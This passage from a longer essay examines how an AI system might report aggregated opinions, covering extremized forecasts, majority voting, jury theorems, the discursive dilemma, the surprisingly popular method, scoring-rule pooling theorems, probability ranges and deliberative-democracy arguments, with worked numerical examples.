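A year later, the same factor made forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 with web search to forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 raised the Brier score by 1.7%, while averaging ten runs lowered it by 6.6%. Rohan Alur worked on both papers and both used ForecastBench, so the conflicting results are more likely due to different questions or models than to different ideas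 of extremizing. GPT-5.1's forecasts may have been less hedged. Either way, an assistant can't assume that √3 is right for every model.

Yuan and colleagues also found that extremizing made related forecasts less consistent. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities should add up to 100%, and the errors in these totals grew by 28%. For example, if three candidates each have a one-in-three chance of winning an election, extremizing each probability separately with √3 turns 33% into 23%, and the total falls to 69%. This happens because the calculation pushes each probability away from 50%, when the natural starting point for three equally likely outcomes is 33%.

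Other recent results are mixed. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a system that runs a model five times. Recalibrating the system's forecasts did not clearly improve them overall with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it raised scores by 0.7 to 1.8 points on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

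Murphy also tried the opposite, moving the pooled forecast towards 50% when the runs disagree. This is reasonable if disagreement is a sign that the model doesn't understand the question. But when Murphy tested different strengths of this adjustment on held-out questions, a strength of zero worked best, which left an ordinary average of the log-odds.

Developers can also fit both the extremizing factor and each model's weight to data. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with 70 AI forecasters in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. One of their rules multiplies each model's log-odds by that model's weight and adds the results, without requiring the weights to add up to one. Weights of 0.8 and 0.7, for instance, add up to 1.5, so they have the same effect as a weighted average followed by extremizing with a factor of 1.5.

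In 11 of the 16 comparison groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model when a learned linear rule combined them. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so luck may account for some of these successes. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

Correlated errors may be part of the reason. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites several studies in which different models tended to make the same mistakes, and more capable models did so more often. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which analysed 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, concludes that the best teams combine accurate models that don't make the same errors. Ten runs of one model share the same training and often find the same news stories, so an assistant that treated them as ten independent forecasts would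 extremize far too much.

### What an extremized figure describes

An extremized figure is an inference about the world, based on people's opinions and on assumptions about their evidence, not a description of what they think. If five experts all say 70% and an assistant reports that "experts put the chance at 84%", the statement is false, even if 84% is the better forecast. The error is harder to notice with the volcano panel's 21%. A user could easily take that for the panel's typical view, because it lies within the range of the experts' answers and is close to expert C's 20%.

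Hidden extremizing can also lead someone else to extremize the same forecast again. Suppose a second assistant finds the 21% on a web page, mistakes it for a plain average and applies its own factor of 1.5. It gets 12%, although neither the experts' forecasts nor the evidence about the volcano has changed.

The case for extremizing is weaker still when no outcome will settle the question. Ten ethicists might each be 70% confident that euthanasia is permissible. To turn that into 84%, an assistant would have to assume that they have separate evidence, and it would have no past outcomes from which to estimate how far to extremize. Extremizing a share of people makes no sense. If 70% of residents want a car-free centre, the quality of their reasons doesn't change that percentage.

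An assistant that gives an extremized forecast should therefore say that the figure is an estimate calculated from the experts' answers, and give those answers too. A user who sees only "84%" can't tell whether the experts said 84% or they all said 70% and the assistant assumed each knew something different.

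## Majority and most common answers

Pooling requires a probability from each person, but on many questions people just take a position, such as that cars should be banned or that a defendant is guilty. An assistant then has only counts, and the simplest verdict is the modal (most common) answer.

### Three nearly equal answers

Suppose 100 residents answer a survey about cars in their city centre. 34 choose a full ban, 33 choose a weekend ban, and 33 choose no ban. The most common answer is a full ban, although 66 residents chose something else. If the whole city were divided in these proportions, a full ban would come first in only about half of random surveys of 1,000 residents.

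The winner also depends on how the survey lists the options. These are the same 100 residents, with the same opinions:

| Options in the survey | Votes | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban / weekend ban / no ban | 34 / 33 / 33 | Full ban |
| Some kind of ban / no ban | 67 / 33 | Some kind of ban |
| Full ban / anything less | 34 / 66 | Anything less |
| Full ban including taxis / full ban except taxis / weekend ban / no ban | 20 / 14 / 33 / 33 | Tie between weekend ban and no ban |

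The full ban might even lose to an option with fewer votes. If its opponents all prefer a weekend ban to a full one, the weekend ban would win a direct vote 66 to 34. An assistant with these figures should say that residents split almost evenly three ways, and give the options as the survey worded them.

### When a majority is evidence

A count can also be evidence about what is true. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what people now call the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and whether one member is right doesn't affect the chances of the others. Then the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group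 of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, List (2002) works out how far a particular vote should change someone's mind. If h people say yes and k say no, then

odds after the vote = odds before × (p/(1 − p))^(h − k).

If people answer independently and each is right with probability p, each yes multiplies the odds that a claim is true by p/(1 − p), and each no divides them by the same amount. Suppose 100 people are each right 60% of the time, and 60 of them say yes. The margin is 20 votes, so starting from even odds, the odds for yes are 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. If the claim had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true beforehand, the same vote would raise that chance to about 77%.

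Only the margin matters in this formula, not the percentage. List points out that a vote of 507 to 493 is therefore stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0. With p at 60%, the odds are 292 to 1 for the first and 130 to 1 for the second. In practice, a vote as close as 507 to 493 is a good reason to doubt the assumptions. If 1,000 independent people each had a 60% chance of being right, about 600 would be on the same side, and a result that close would almost never happen.

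Independence is usually the weakest assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, because people who never speak to each other may still have seen the same evidence. Suppose the 60 people who say yes are repeating one newspaper, the 40 who say no are repeating another, and each newspaper is right 60% of the time. Then there are only two pieces of evidence, and they cancel out, so the odds are 1 to 1 rather than the 3,300 to 1 they would be if the answers were independent.

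Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider people who interpret shared evidence for themselves. Suppose 100 people read a report that has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer, and each has a 60% chance of interpreting it correctly. If one reader says yes, the claim has a 52% chance of being true. If 60 of the 100 say yes, the report almost certainly supports yes, but the claim still has only a 60% chance of being true, and adding more readers can't raise it above that. An assistant that counts news articles or web pages has the same problem if they all rely on one study.

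People may also copy someone influential. Dietrich and Spiekermann report in *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter, that the majority of a huge group still reaches the right answer if each person's chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the chance that someone who doesn't copy is right. If p is 60%, that limit is one in six. Above the limit, the majority is wrong when the influential person is wrong.

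Dietrich and Spiekermann explain why the theorem can't be rescued by looking only at cases in which the evidence is the same. People who interpret that evidence separately are then independent, but some evidence is misleading, as when an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security video. Most jurors will then be wrong, so p is below 50%. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the second assumption with a weaker one, that people are, for example, 70% reliable on a question at least as often as they are 30% reliable. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but even an enormous group can be wrong.

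List's formula also assumes that people recognize a true claim as easily as a false one. Suppose instead that 80% of people say yes when a claim is true and 40% say yes when it is false. They are usually right in both cases. Yet if 60 out of 100 say yes, the odds are more than 10 to 1 that the claim is false. Sixty is 20 away from the expected count in either case, but counts vary less around 80 than around 40, so 60 is less likely if the claim is true.

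The theorem extends to questions with more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by List and Robert Goodin in which each person only has to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. With three options, a 34% chance of choosing the right answer and a 33% chance of choosing each wrong one is enough in principle, but it would take about 25,000 independent people for the most common answer to be right 95% of the time.

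### Questions without an agreed fact

The odds of 3,300 to 1 that yes is correct make sense only if the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. There is such an answer to whether a defendant committed a crime, but probably not to whether anchovy ice cream is nice.

Some critics of jury theorems think political choices express values or preferences, so a majority has no truth to find. One reply is that the theorem doesn't need universal moral truths, only a standard that the society had settled before the vote. The wording of the question can also matter. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the example of Britain's membership of the European Union. Asking people whether they "prefer" to remain is about their wishes, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" seems to be about a fact. The 2016 referendum asked what the country "should" do, which could be either.

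Even if there is a correct answer about euthanasia, an assistant would need some reason to think that people find it more than half the time. If they are right only 40% of the time, a 60 to 40 vote for "yes" makes "no" the better answer, again by 3,300 to 1. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an argument that people can't be wrong so consistently for long, because anyone who noticed could reverse all their judgements. That is plausible for forecasts of rain, but much less so for euthanasia, where no later event would reveal the mistake. People also get many of their moral views from the same religions and traditions, so a thousand votes may contain only a few independent judgements.

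If residents vote on whether a car-free centre would be good for them personally, and they are usually right about that, a large majority in favour is good evidence that most residents would benefit, but it doesn't show that banning cars would be fair to the rest.

### Three judges and one contract

Majority answers to related questions can contradict each other. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and not otherwise. The three judges vote as follows:

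| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each worker thinks a different condition fails, so all three reject the plan, even though two of the three accept each condition.

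An assistant that gave the majority answer to every question could tell one user that there was a valid contract, another that the defendant breached it, and a third that the defendant isn't liable.

The court could vote only on the first two questions and work out the third from those answers, which would make the defendant liable. Or it could vote only on liability, and the defendant would win. Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose the defendant is liable, and each judge on a very large court has a 60% chance of being right about each of the first two questions, independently. The majority will almost certainly be right on each question, but only 36% of the judges will be right on both, so a direct vote on liability will almost certainly give the wrong answer. If the judges were better at recognizing liability than at explaining it, the direct vote could be more accurate.

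List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group has to judge at least two claims and also whether both are true. No rule that meets three conditions can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements that includes everything that follows from them. The conditions are that the rule accepts any combination of individually consistent views (universal domain), treats all members alike (anonymity), and bases the group's answer on each claim only on the members' answers to that claim, in the same way for every claim (systematicity).

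Any solution has to give up at least one of these requirements. Deciding liability from the other two votes gives up systematicity, and letting a chief judge decide gives up anonymity. Majority voting can also give consistent verdicts if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every claim, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every claim, so it is consistent because that person is.

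In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) drop the requirement that the rule treat every claim alike and instead require that the group accept anything its members all accept. If the claims are connected closely enough, the only rules left are dictatorships. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings of three or more options follows as a special case.

This second result doesn't apply to the contract case, which is too simple. The court could answer yes to a question only if all three judges do, and no otherwise. If it says yes to both the contract and the breach, every judge must have said yes to both, and therefore to liability. The answers are always consistent and no judge is a dictator, but a single no vote is enough to make the court's answer no.

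For probabilities, similar conditions lead to linear pooling (a weighted average) rather than dictatorship. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, explain the difference by writing yes as 1 and no as 0. A weighted average of ones and zeros is usually a fraction, which is acceptable as a probability but not as a yes or a no. The only way to guarantee a 1 or a 0 is to give one person all the weight.

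Averaging the three judges' votes gives 67% for a valid contract, 67% for a breach and 33% for both. These figures are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when someone rounds them to yes, yes and no. An assistant can avoid it by reporting that two of the three judges found a valid contract, two found a breach, and only one found both.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a method for reaching a single verdict that can differ from the majority answer. People answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

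One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. Yes therefore got fewer votes than predicted, and the method correctly selected no.

To explain why this should work, Prelec and colleagues imagine that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. The majority says yes in both cases, so the majority answer alone can't distinguish them. Everyone knows these two figures but not which applies, so their predictions average between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so about 60% say yes, which is below the average prediction.

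Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues show this with a model of two questions that get identical votes and confidence levels but have different correct answers. One of the questions is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| In the model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
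| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

They tested the method on 490 items, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even vote and the method had less chance to overrule the majority. On the items where people also rated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

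The art results show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional leaned towards a low price because they knew that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted that knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

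Prelec and colleagues note that the method can only find the answer best supported by the evidence people have, and that this evidence may be misleading. They also recommend it for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as disputes in history or law. But their proof assumes that there is a correct answer and that people's votes and predictions depend on it in a particular way. On a question of values, the method may simply favour a minority whose size others underestimate. Small mistakes in the predictions can also change the result. If 3% of people say the Earth is flat and people predict, on average, that 2% will say so, the surprisingly popular answer is that the Earth is flat.

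Most opinion surveys don't ask people to predict other people's answers, so an assistant usually can't apply the method to existing results. When it can, it should report the vote alongside the method's answer, since a user who hears only "no" might assume that most people said no.

*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020) later tested the method on predictions of American football games, basketball games and US elections. The method did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when the participants had demonstrated expertise. This advantage was much smaller than on state capitals, perhaps because nobody knows the result of a future game the way some people know the capital of Pennsylvania.

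Rankings are harder, because even five items can be ranked in 120 ways, and few people could predict how common each would be. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) avoids this problem by asking people for only part of a ranking and a simpler prediction. In its experiments, even a little information about what people expected others to say was enough to improve on ordinary voting rules.

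## The forecasting argument for a single number

A common argument for giving a single verdict comes from forecasting. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a hypothetical meteorologist advising the governor of Florida. Three equally trusted weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami directly. The governor has to decide whether to order a mass evacuation, and wants one number.

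The argument has four steps. First, someone who has to act needs a probability. If evacuating does a third as much harm as leaving people in the path of a direct hit, the governor should evacuate when the chance of a hit is above one in three, and three separate percentages don't settle whether it is. Second, anyone can compare forecasting methods by scoring their forecasts against what happened. Third, pooled forecasts usually score better than those of a forecaster picked at random. Fourth, most users have neither the time nor the training to pool probabilities well, so the assistant should do it for them.

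Forecasting researchers broadly accept the third step. Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, reports general agreement that combined predictions typically beat individual ones, but no consensus on how to combine them. The choice of method can affect the decision. The linear pool of the three hurricane models is 35% and the logarithmic pool is 31%, so the governor would evacuate under one rule and not under the other.

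### Why the average beats a random expert

For the linear pool and the Brier score, the third step is a theorem. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the average of the experts' probabilities p_1 to p_n. Each expert's error has two parts:

p_i − y = (p_i − m) + (m − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(p_i − y)² = (p_i − m)² + 2(p_i − m)(m − y) + (m − y)².

Now average this over all the experts. The middle term disappears, because the experts' differences from their own mean add up to zero. That leaves

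average of (p_i − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (p_i − m)².

The left side is the experts' average Brier score. On the right are the Brier score of the pooled forecast and the variance of the experts' opinions. Variance is never negative, so the pool always scores at least as well as the experts do on average, and strictly better unless they all agree. For the volcano panel, the figures are:

| | Credence | Score if no eruption | Score if eruption | Squared distance from 35% |
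|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0900 |
| B | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.0625 |
| C | 20% | 0.0400 | 0.6400 | 0.0225 |
| D | 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.0225 |
| E | 90% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.3025 |
| Average of the five | | 0.2225 | 0.5225 | 0.1000 |
| Linear pool | 35% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | |

Lower scores are better, and the pool beats the experts' average by exactly 0.10 whether or not the volcano erupts.

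The pool can still score worse than most of the experts. If there is no eruption, A, B and C all score better than the pool's 35% forecast, so an expert picked at random would have a 60% chance of beating it. The pool still scores better than the experts do on average, because E would score so badly.

Averaging improves scores most where experts disagree most, but that doesn't make the pooled forecast more accurate there. The first section described two groups of ten experts, one unanimous at 50% and the other split between 5% and 95%. Both groups' average forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. Members of the unanimous group also score 0.25, so pooling gains nothing. Members of the split group score 0.4525 on average, so pooling gains 0.2025, but only because their individual forecasts score worse.

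Elkin and Pettigrew, who call this result the Diversity Prediction Theorem, show that the average is the only estimate with this guarantee when experts are estimating a quantity that could take any value. On yes-or-no questions, other estimates can have it too. For the volcano panel, any forecast between about 28% and 47% is certain to beat the experts' average score. That range includes the logarithmic pool's 30% but not the median of 20%, which would score 0.64 if the volcano erupted, worse than the experts' average.

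### Matching the pool to the score

Neyman and Roughgarden generalize the result to other proper scoring rules, which grade forecasts so that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Under one such rule, the Brier score, lower scores are better, and someone who believes that rain is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%.

Their theorem depends on how much a forecaster's score changes with the outcome, which they call exposure. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says p scores p² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)² if it does, a difference of 2p − 1. Under the log score, the difference is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the log-odds. Writing g(p) for the exposure, they define the pooled forecast p* by

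g(p*) = w_1 × g(p_1) + … + w_n × g(p_n).

The pool's exposure is the weighted average of the experts' exposures. Under the Brier score, an expert's exposure is 2p − 1, and averaging that is the same as averaging the probabilities, so the result is the linear pool. Under the log score, the exposure is the log-odds, so the result is the logarithmic pool.

The theorem is that this pool has the largest guaranteed gain in score over an expert chosen at random, where each expert's chance of being chosen equals their weight. Because the exposures match, a different outcome would change the pool's score and the experts' weighted average score by the same amount, so the gain is the same whichever outcome occurs. A different forecast could guarantee as large a gain only if it scored at least as well as the pool under every outcome. But then someone who believed the pooled figure could report the other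 forecast without lowering their expected score, which a proper scoring rule doesn't allow.

| Gain over a random volcano expert | If no eruption | If eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, linear pool | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Brier score, logarithmic pool | 0.135 | 0.027 |
| Log score, linear pool | 0.244 | 0.491 |
| Log score, logarithmic pool | 0.324 | 0.324 |

Each pool has the better worst case under its own score, so the theorem doesn't show that either pool is better in general. Someone still has to choose the score, which Neyman and Roughgarden treat as a value judgement. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The difference between 1% and 0.1% may matter a great deal to someone planning for rare disasters but won't matter to someone deciding whether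 to carry an umbrella. An assistant that doesn't know which errors matter to the user has no neutral way to choose a score.

The assistant also has to choose how much weight to give each expert. Neyman and Roughgarden show that, with a bounded score such as Brier, it can adjust the weights after each outcome and eventually do nearly as well per question as the best fixed weights would have done. The log score has no upper limit, so one expert who gives almost no chance to something that then happens can cause a loss too big to recover from. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, get a similar guarantee for the logarithmic pool by assuming that every expert is calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. If an expert who says 0.1% is calibrated, that figure is strong evidence, and it makes sense for the logarithmic pool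 to give it so much influence. An assistant that collects percentages from news articles doesn't know whether the people who gave them are calibrated.

Elkin and Pettigrew suggest a further test for any figure presented as a group's opinion. The members should not all expect the same alternative to be more accurate. Only linear pools pass, whatever their weights. On a yes-or-no question, this allows any figure from the lowest credence to the highest. It rules out extremizing five forecasts of 70% into a single forecast of 84%, since all five experts would expect 70% to be more accurate. With more than two options, the test can also rule out the logarithmic pool, as in the earlier example where two experts both gave a small eruption 10% and the pool gave it 15%.

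### What a study would be worth

The theorems compare the pool with a randomly chosen expert, but nobody proposes that an assistant should report one expert at random. An assistant can also show a user all five credences along with their average. So the accuracy of pooling is a reason to calculate a pooled figure, but not to leave out the opinions behind it. Leaving them out is justified only if they make no difference to what the user should do.

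For a single immediate decision, that can be true. Suppose a user can take or decline a bet that pays 1 if a volcano erupts and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the chance of an eruption is 50%, the bet is worth nothing on average, whichever of the two groups of ten the figure comes from.

But now suppose the user could first pay for a study that would show which camp in the split group is right, and that either camp is equally likely to be. If the study supports the 95% camp, the user takes the bet, which is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If it supports the 5% camp, the user declines and gets nothing. Before the study, the user can therefore expect

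½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0 = 0.45,

compared with zero without it. The study is worth buying at any price below 0.45. For someone facing the unanimous group, the same study is worth nothing, because there are no camps to choose between and the probability stays at 50%.

Other research could still help the second user. An instrument that showed for certain whether the volcano would erupt would be worth 0.50 in either case. The spread of opinion shows how much the user could gain by settling the experts' dispute, which the user can't tell from "50%" alone.

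A supporter of single numbers could point out that the assistant can sometimes do this calculation too and recommend the study. But to do so, it would need to know what the user is deciding, what a study would cost and how long the decision can wait, and people often don't mention any of this when they ask a question.

The spread can also show that a dispute doesn't matter to a decision. If a family living near the volcano would move away for any risk above 4%, all five experts give them reason to go. The family doesn't need to know which expert is right, and a new study would probably be a waste of money. If they would move only for a risk above 30%, the decision depends on whom they believe.

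### One surveyor may simply be wrong

In an online debate about pooling rules, one participant imagined two surveyors inspecting a holiday rental. One puts the chance that it will collapse on any given night at 50%, and the other at one in ten trillion. Logarithmic pooling gives a chance of about one in three million, which sounds safe enough to stay the night. Linear pooling gives 25%, a risk nobody should take.

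If exactly one surveyor is right and each is equally likely to be, the case is like the two urns, and 25% is the correct figure for tonight. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities in a milder case, where one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener has no idea which to trust. Averaging gives 5.5%, while the logarithmic pool gives 3.2%.

Even then, the 25% is useful only for the first night. The house is equally likely to last two nights or ten trillion on average, so its expected life is about five trillion nights, but someone who knew only the 25% would expect about four. If the house is still standing after ten nights, the first surveyor is almost certainly wrong, and the chance of a collapse on the eleventh night is about 0.05%, not the 25% they would still predict.

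Others objected that neither estimate is believable. A 50% chance of collapse tonight would fit only a building that was visibly falling down, and a figure like one in ten trillion usually comes from a calculation that ignores its own possible errors. If the second surveyor had allowed for error and said 0.01%, the logarithmic pool would have been 1%. The criticism is fair, but it also strengthens the case for showing both estimates. Anyone who saw two estimates so far apart would ask what the first surveyor had found, while a guest told only "25%" would have no reason to ask. Learning of a cracked beam or a typing error would settle the matter better than any formula.

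### Keeping a range

Some researchers think a single figure conveys too much certainty when the evidence is poor. Manski (2019), in *Lure of Incredible Certitude*, complains that economists and others commonly report point predictions with "incredible certitude". Philosophers have developed a more radical alternative, imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief as a set of probabilities, often a range.

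Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects probability ranges but gives an example that makes them look attractive. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is hard to defend any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and a range like "10% to 80%" seems more honest.

A range can also distinguish between good evidence for 50% and no evidence at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin nobody has seen tossed. Supporters of single numbers say 50% for both and reply that the difference shows in how far new evidence moves each figure. If the next toss lands heads, the first figure rises to about 50.5%, while the second rises to 67% for someone who began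 by thinking every bias equally likely. This may describe the person's beliefs well, but a user who hears only "50%" can't tell whether it rests on good evidence or none.

For a group, the simplest method is to keep everyone's probabilities as a set. The volcano panel's opinion is then its five probabilities, or the range from 5% to 90%. Elkin and Pettigrew show that this method satisfies all three of the earlier pooling axioms without a dictator, which no single pooled probability can do when there are more than two options.

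Keeping the set also preserves agreements that averaging destroys. Suppose two experts agree that the eruptions of two distant volcanoes are independent. One gives each volcano a 1/3 chance of erupting and the other gives each 2/3, so their probabilities that both will erupt are 1/9 and 4/9. The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities, which gives 1/2 for each volcano and 5/18 for both. If the pooled probabilities kept the eruptions independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. Because 5/18 is higher, learning that one volcano has erupted raises the pooled probability that the other will. This is partly reasonable, since an eruption would suggest that the second expert is right, but neither expert believes that the volcanoes are connected.

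One extremist can stretch a range almost from 0% to 100%, and a range has no weights for discounting that person's view. In the volcano panel, Expert E alone raises the top of the range from 50% to 90%. Listing each credence with the number of people who hold it avoids this problem.

A range may also leave the user unable to decide. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) explains that one option is clearly better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. With probabilities from 5% to 90%, the bet on the volcano has an expected value between −0.90 and +0.80, so neither taking it nor declining it is clearly better. The user needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst case or going by the average.

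Elga argues that no such rule is satisfactory. Someone whose probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80% is offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather, so refusing both is a mistake. But Bet A is attractive only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B only if it is above 40%. The range extends past both thresholds, so many of the proposed rules allow the person to refuse each bet in turn.

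The person could avoid this by betting according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. Elga objects that they would then value a ticket paying $100 for rain at exactly $45, just like someone with a single probability, so the range would serve no purpose. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

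There are two more technical objections to reporting a range. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses cases in which a wide range doesn't narrow as evidence arrives. If the set includes every possible starting opinion about a coin, however stubborn, then even after a thousand heads in a row some opinion in the set will still give heads a tiny probability. Ranges are also hard to grade. Singh and colleagues cite several proofs that no ordinary scoring rule can always reward people for reporting exactly the range they believe. They get around this by having the decision-maker tell the forecaster in advance only how likely it is to use each method of turning the range into a decision, such as averaging or assuming the worst. The forecaster doesn't know which method will be used, so it can't tailor the report to one of them.

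These objections mostly apply to holding a range as one's own belief, which an assistant doesn't have to do when it reports other people's opinions. Each of the five volcano experts gave a single probability, which anyone can score with the Brier rule. The assistant can list all five and add that their average is 35%. A user who then acted on 35% would take a bet like Elga's Bet A and refuse one like Bet B, which is consistent. The user would also still know that the experts disagreed.

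### Where the argument stops

The Brier proof requires y to be either 0 or 1, but nobody has to find out which. The average of scholars' credences about who wrote Shakespeare's plays is therefore closer to the truth, in squared error, than a randomly chosen scholar's credence, even if the question is never settled. The second step of the argument fails because, without outcomes, nobody can score the scholars, learn whom to trust or check whether they are calibrated. The only remaining guarantee is that the average is closer to the truth than a random pick, and this would hold even if all the scholars had made the same mistake.

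Matters of taste have no correct answer y. Whether moral questions have one is disputed. If they do, averaging ten ethicists' credences about euthanasia would be more accurate than choosing one ethicist's at random. But the first step of the argument has a problem here, because a probability is useful for a decision only alongside the losses from being wrong. The governor could work out that evacuation was worthwhile above one in three because the losses from evacuating and from a direct hit were already given. A legislator who hears that euthanasia is "70% likely to be permissible" still has to compare the harm of forbidding something permissible with the harm of allowing something wrong. People who disagree about euthanasia disagree about that comparison too, so the pooled figure leaves much of the original question unsettled, even without the objection that people should make such decisions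 for themselves.

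## The deliberative argument for showing the range of views

Some political philosophers think a decision that binds other people has to rest on reasons that those people can hear and challenge. This idea, known as deliberative democracy, is the main argument for showing users a range of views instead of a verdict. Even if an assistant could predict exactly how a city would vote on a car-free centre, these philosophers would object to an answer that gave only the result.

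### What four theories ask of an adviser

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a dispute don't know even that side well. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) summarize Mill as thinking that people learn the basis for their own positions only through disagreement. He thought people should hear opposing views from those who believe them, not only from a teacher, and "in their most plausible and persuasive form".

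An assistant is like Mill's teacher in that it describes views that other people hold. It can get closer to Mill's standard by quoting those people and giving the arguments they would choose, rather than the ones that are easiest to answer. Percentages do little to help meet that standard. Mill thought that even a single dissenter deserved a hearing, so a view's popularity can't determine whether it is included.

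The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a law is legitimate only if it "can meet with the assent of all citizens" in a properly conducted discussion. Nobody with something relevant to contribute should be left out of such a discussion, and people should change their minds because of what Habermas called "the unforced force of the better argument", not because of threats or manipulation. Stray (2025) takes up this phrase in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*.

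An adviser who followed Habermas would give arguments that the user can question and look for contributions that the usual sources omit. A bare percentage does neither. "70% of residents support the ban" gives an opponent no argument to answer, and it may make them go along with the majority. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention critics who see pressure to conform even in face-to-face discussions, where people at least hear each other's reasons. By the jury theorem, such a count can be evidence on a question of fact, but the theorem is little help in deciding whether quiet streets are worth more than easy parking.

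John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), starts from the observation that people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree about religion and morality. When basic laws are at stake, he wants citizens to give public reasons, which people with other faiths and philosophies could accept. Groups may also support the same principle for different moral reasons, which Rawls calls an overlapping consensus. Dryzek and Niemeyer quote the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's example of religious toleration, which a Christian may support because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, and a secular follower of John Locke because force can't change what people believe.

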